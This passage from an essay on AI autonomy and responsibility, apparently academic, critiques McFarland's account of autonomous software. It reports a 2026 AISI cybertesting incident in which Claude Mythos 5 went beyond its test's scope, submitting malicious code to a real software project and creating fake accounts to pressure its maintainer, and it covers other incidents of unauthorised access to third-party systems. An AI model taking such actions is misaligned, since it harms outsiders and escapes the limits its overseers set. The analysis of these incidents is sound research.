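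Mayhem was still much weaker than human specialists. It came last of fifteen in a similar tournament for people at the neighbouring DEF CON conference. In 2021, Tammet thought AI was far from able to replace a specialist in complex attacks. He expected it to replace specialists in cyber defence only after fully autonomous cars were in large-scale use, though he allowed that DARPA's first contest might prove a landmark. He was writing before there were AI agents built on large language models. DARPA brought these agents into the field with a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025.

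### An attack outside the test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that AI models had acted against real people during its tests of their hacking ability. One was Claude Mythos 5, made by the US company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice then, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

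In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026) in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The testers intended the model to decide for itself how to reach the data, but they did not intend it to attack a stranger, whereas Mayhem's choices were surprising but permitted.

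A defender of McFarland could argue that people had control in advance, through their decisions about the test, and used it badly. They had connected the test to the internet. According to the news site Cyber Daily, a configuration error had also left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The site also quoted AISI as saying that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

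That explanation fits some other incidents well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. The people running the tests had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

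It is less convincing for the AISI incident. In its first report, in August, AISI could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. The model's written reasoning often treated the people it was targeting as simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

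AISI was investigating an incident in its own test, so it had some interest in who was blamed. But Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic, which had the opposite interest, also considered the model's behaviour severe. Alignment training failed here as a form of control in advance, which is supposed to make a model act as people intend and respect the limits they set.

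The case also reveals an ambiguity in McFarland's definition. He calls a system autonomous if, without continuing instructions, it can behave as its operator wishes or achieve the goals its operator gave it. For a thermostat, these two abilities are the same. But a model that tries to reach its assigned goal by attacking an outsider may be able to achieve the goal while failing badly to behave as its operator wishes.

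### Whether trained models are human-written instructions

McFarland describes autonomous software as essentially "human-written instructions" that human-made computers execute, and he expects this to remain so barring "a major technological shift". A large language model fits this description only in part. Its developers are responsible for the programs that train and run it, but the program that runs it does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is drafting a letter or attacking a network. The model's behavior depends on the text it receives and on billions of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. People chose the training data and method, but nobody wrote the weights, and the code contains no instruction to create a fake account.

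DeepLocker, malware that IBM researchers demonstrated in 2018, falls between McFarland's imaginary database weapon and the AISI incident. As Trusilo and Burri describe it, the program appears benign until a neural network identifies its intended target by face, voice or location. The database weapon's developers wrote a description of the target that another programmer could read. DeepLocker's developers also chose the target, but relied on a trained network to recognise it. In the AISI incident, people chose neither the outside target nor the method of attack.

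Read literally, McFarland's exception does not apply to language models, because the passage is about computers that execute stored programs, and language models run on such computers. He also discusses neural networks later in the chapter, so he cannot have meant that any trained software would be a major shift.

However, McFarland relies on the claim that humans write a computer's instructions to show that developers have already made the choices that software appears to make. The argument works for the database weapon because someone wrote down both the condition for attacking and the response. It doesn't work for a general-purpose model that receives its task in ordinary language, since the model may face choices nobody considered beforehand. The basic design of the computer is the same, but the way people specify its behaviour has changed. People still build these models, train them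 and decide where to run them, but that does not show that they chose each target.
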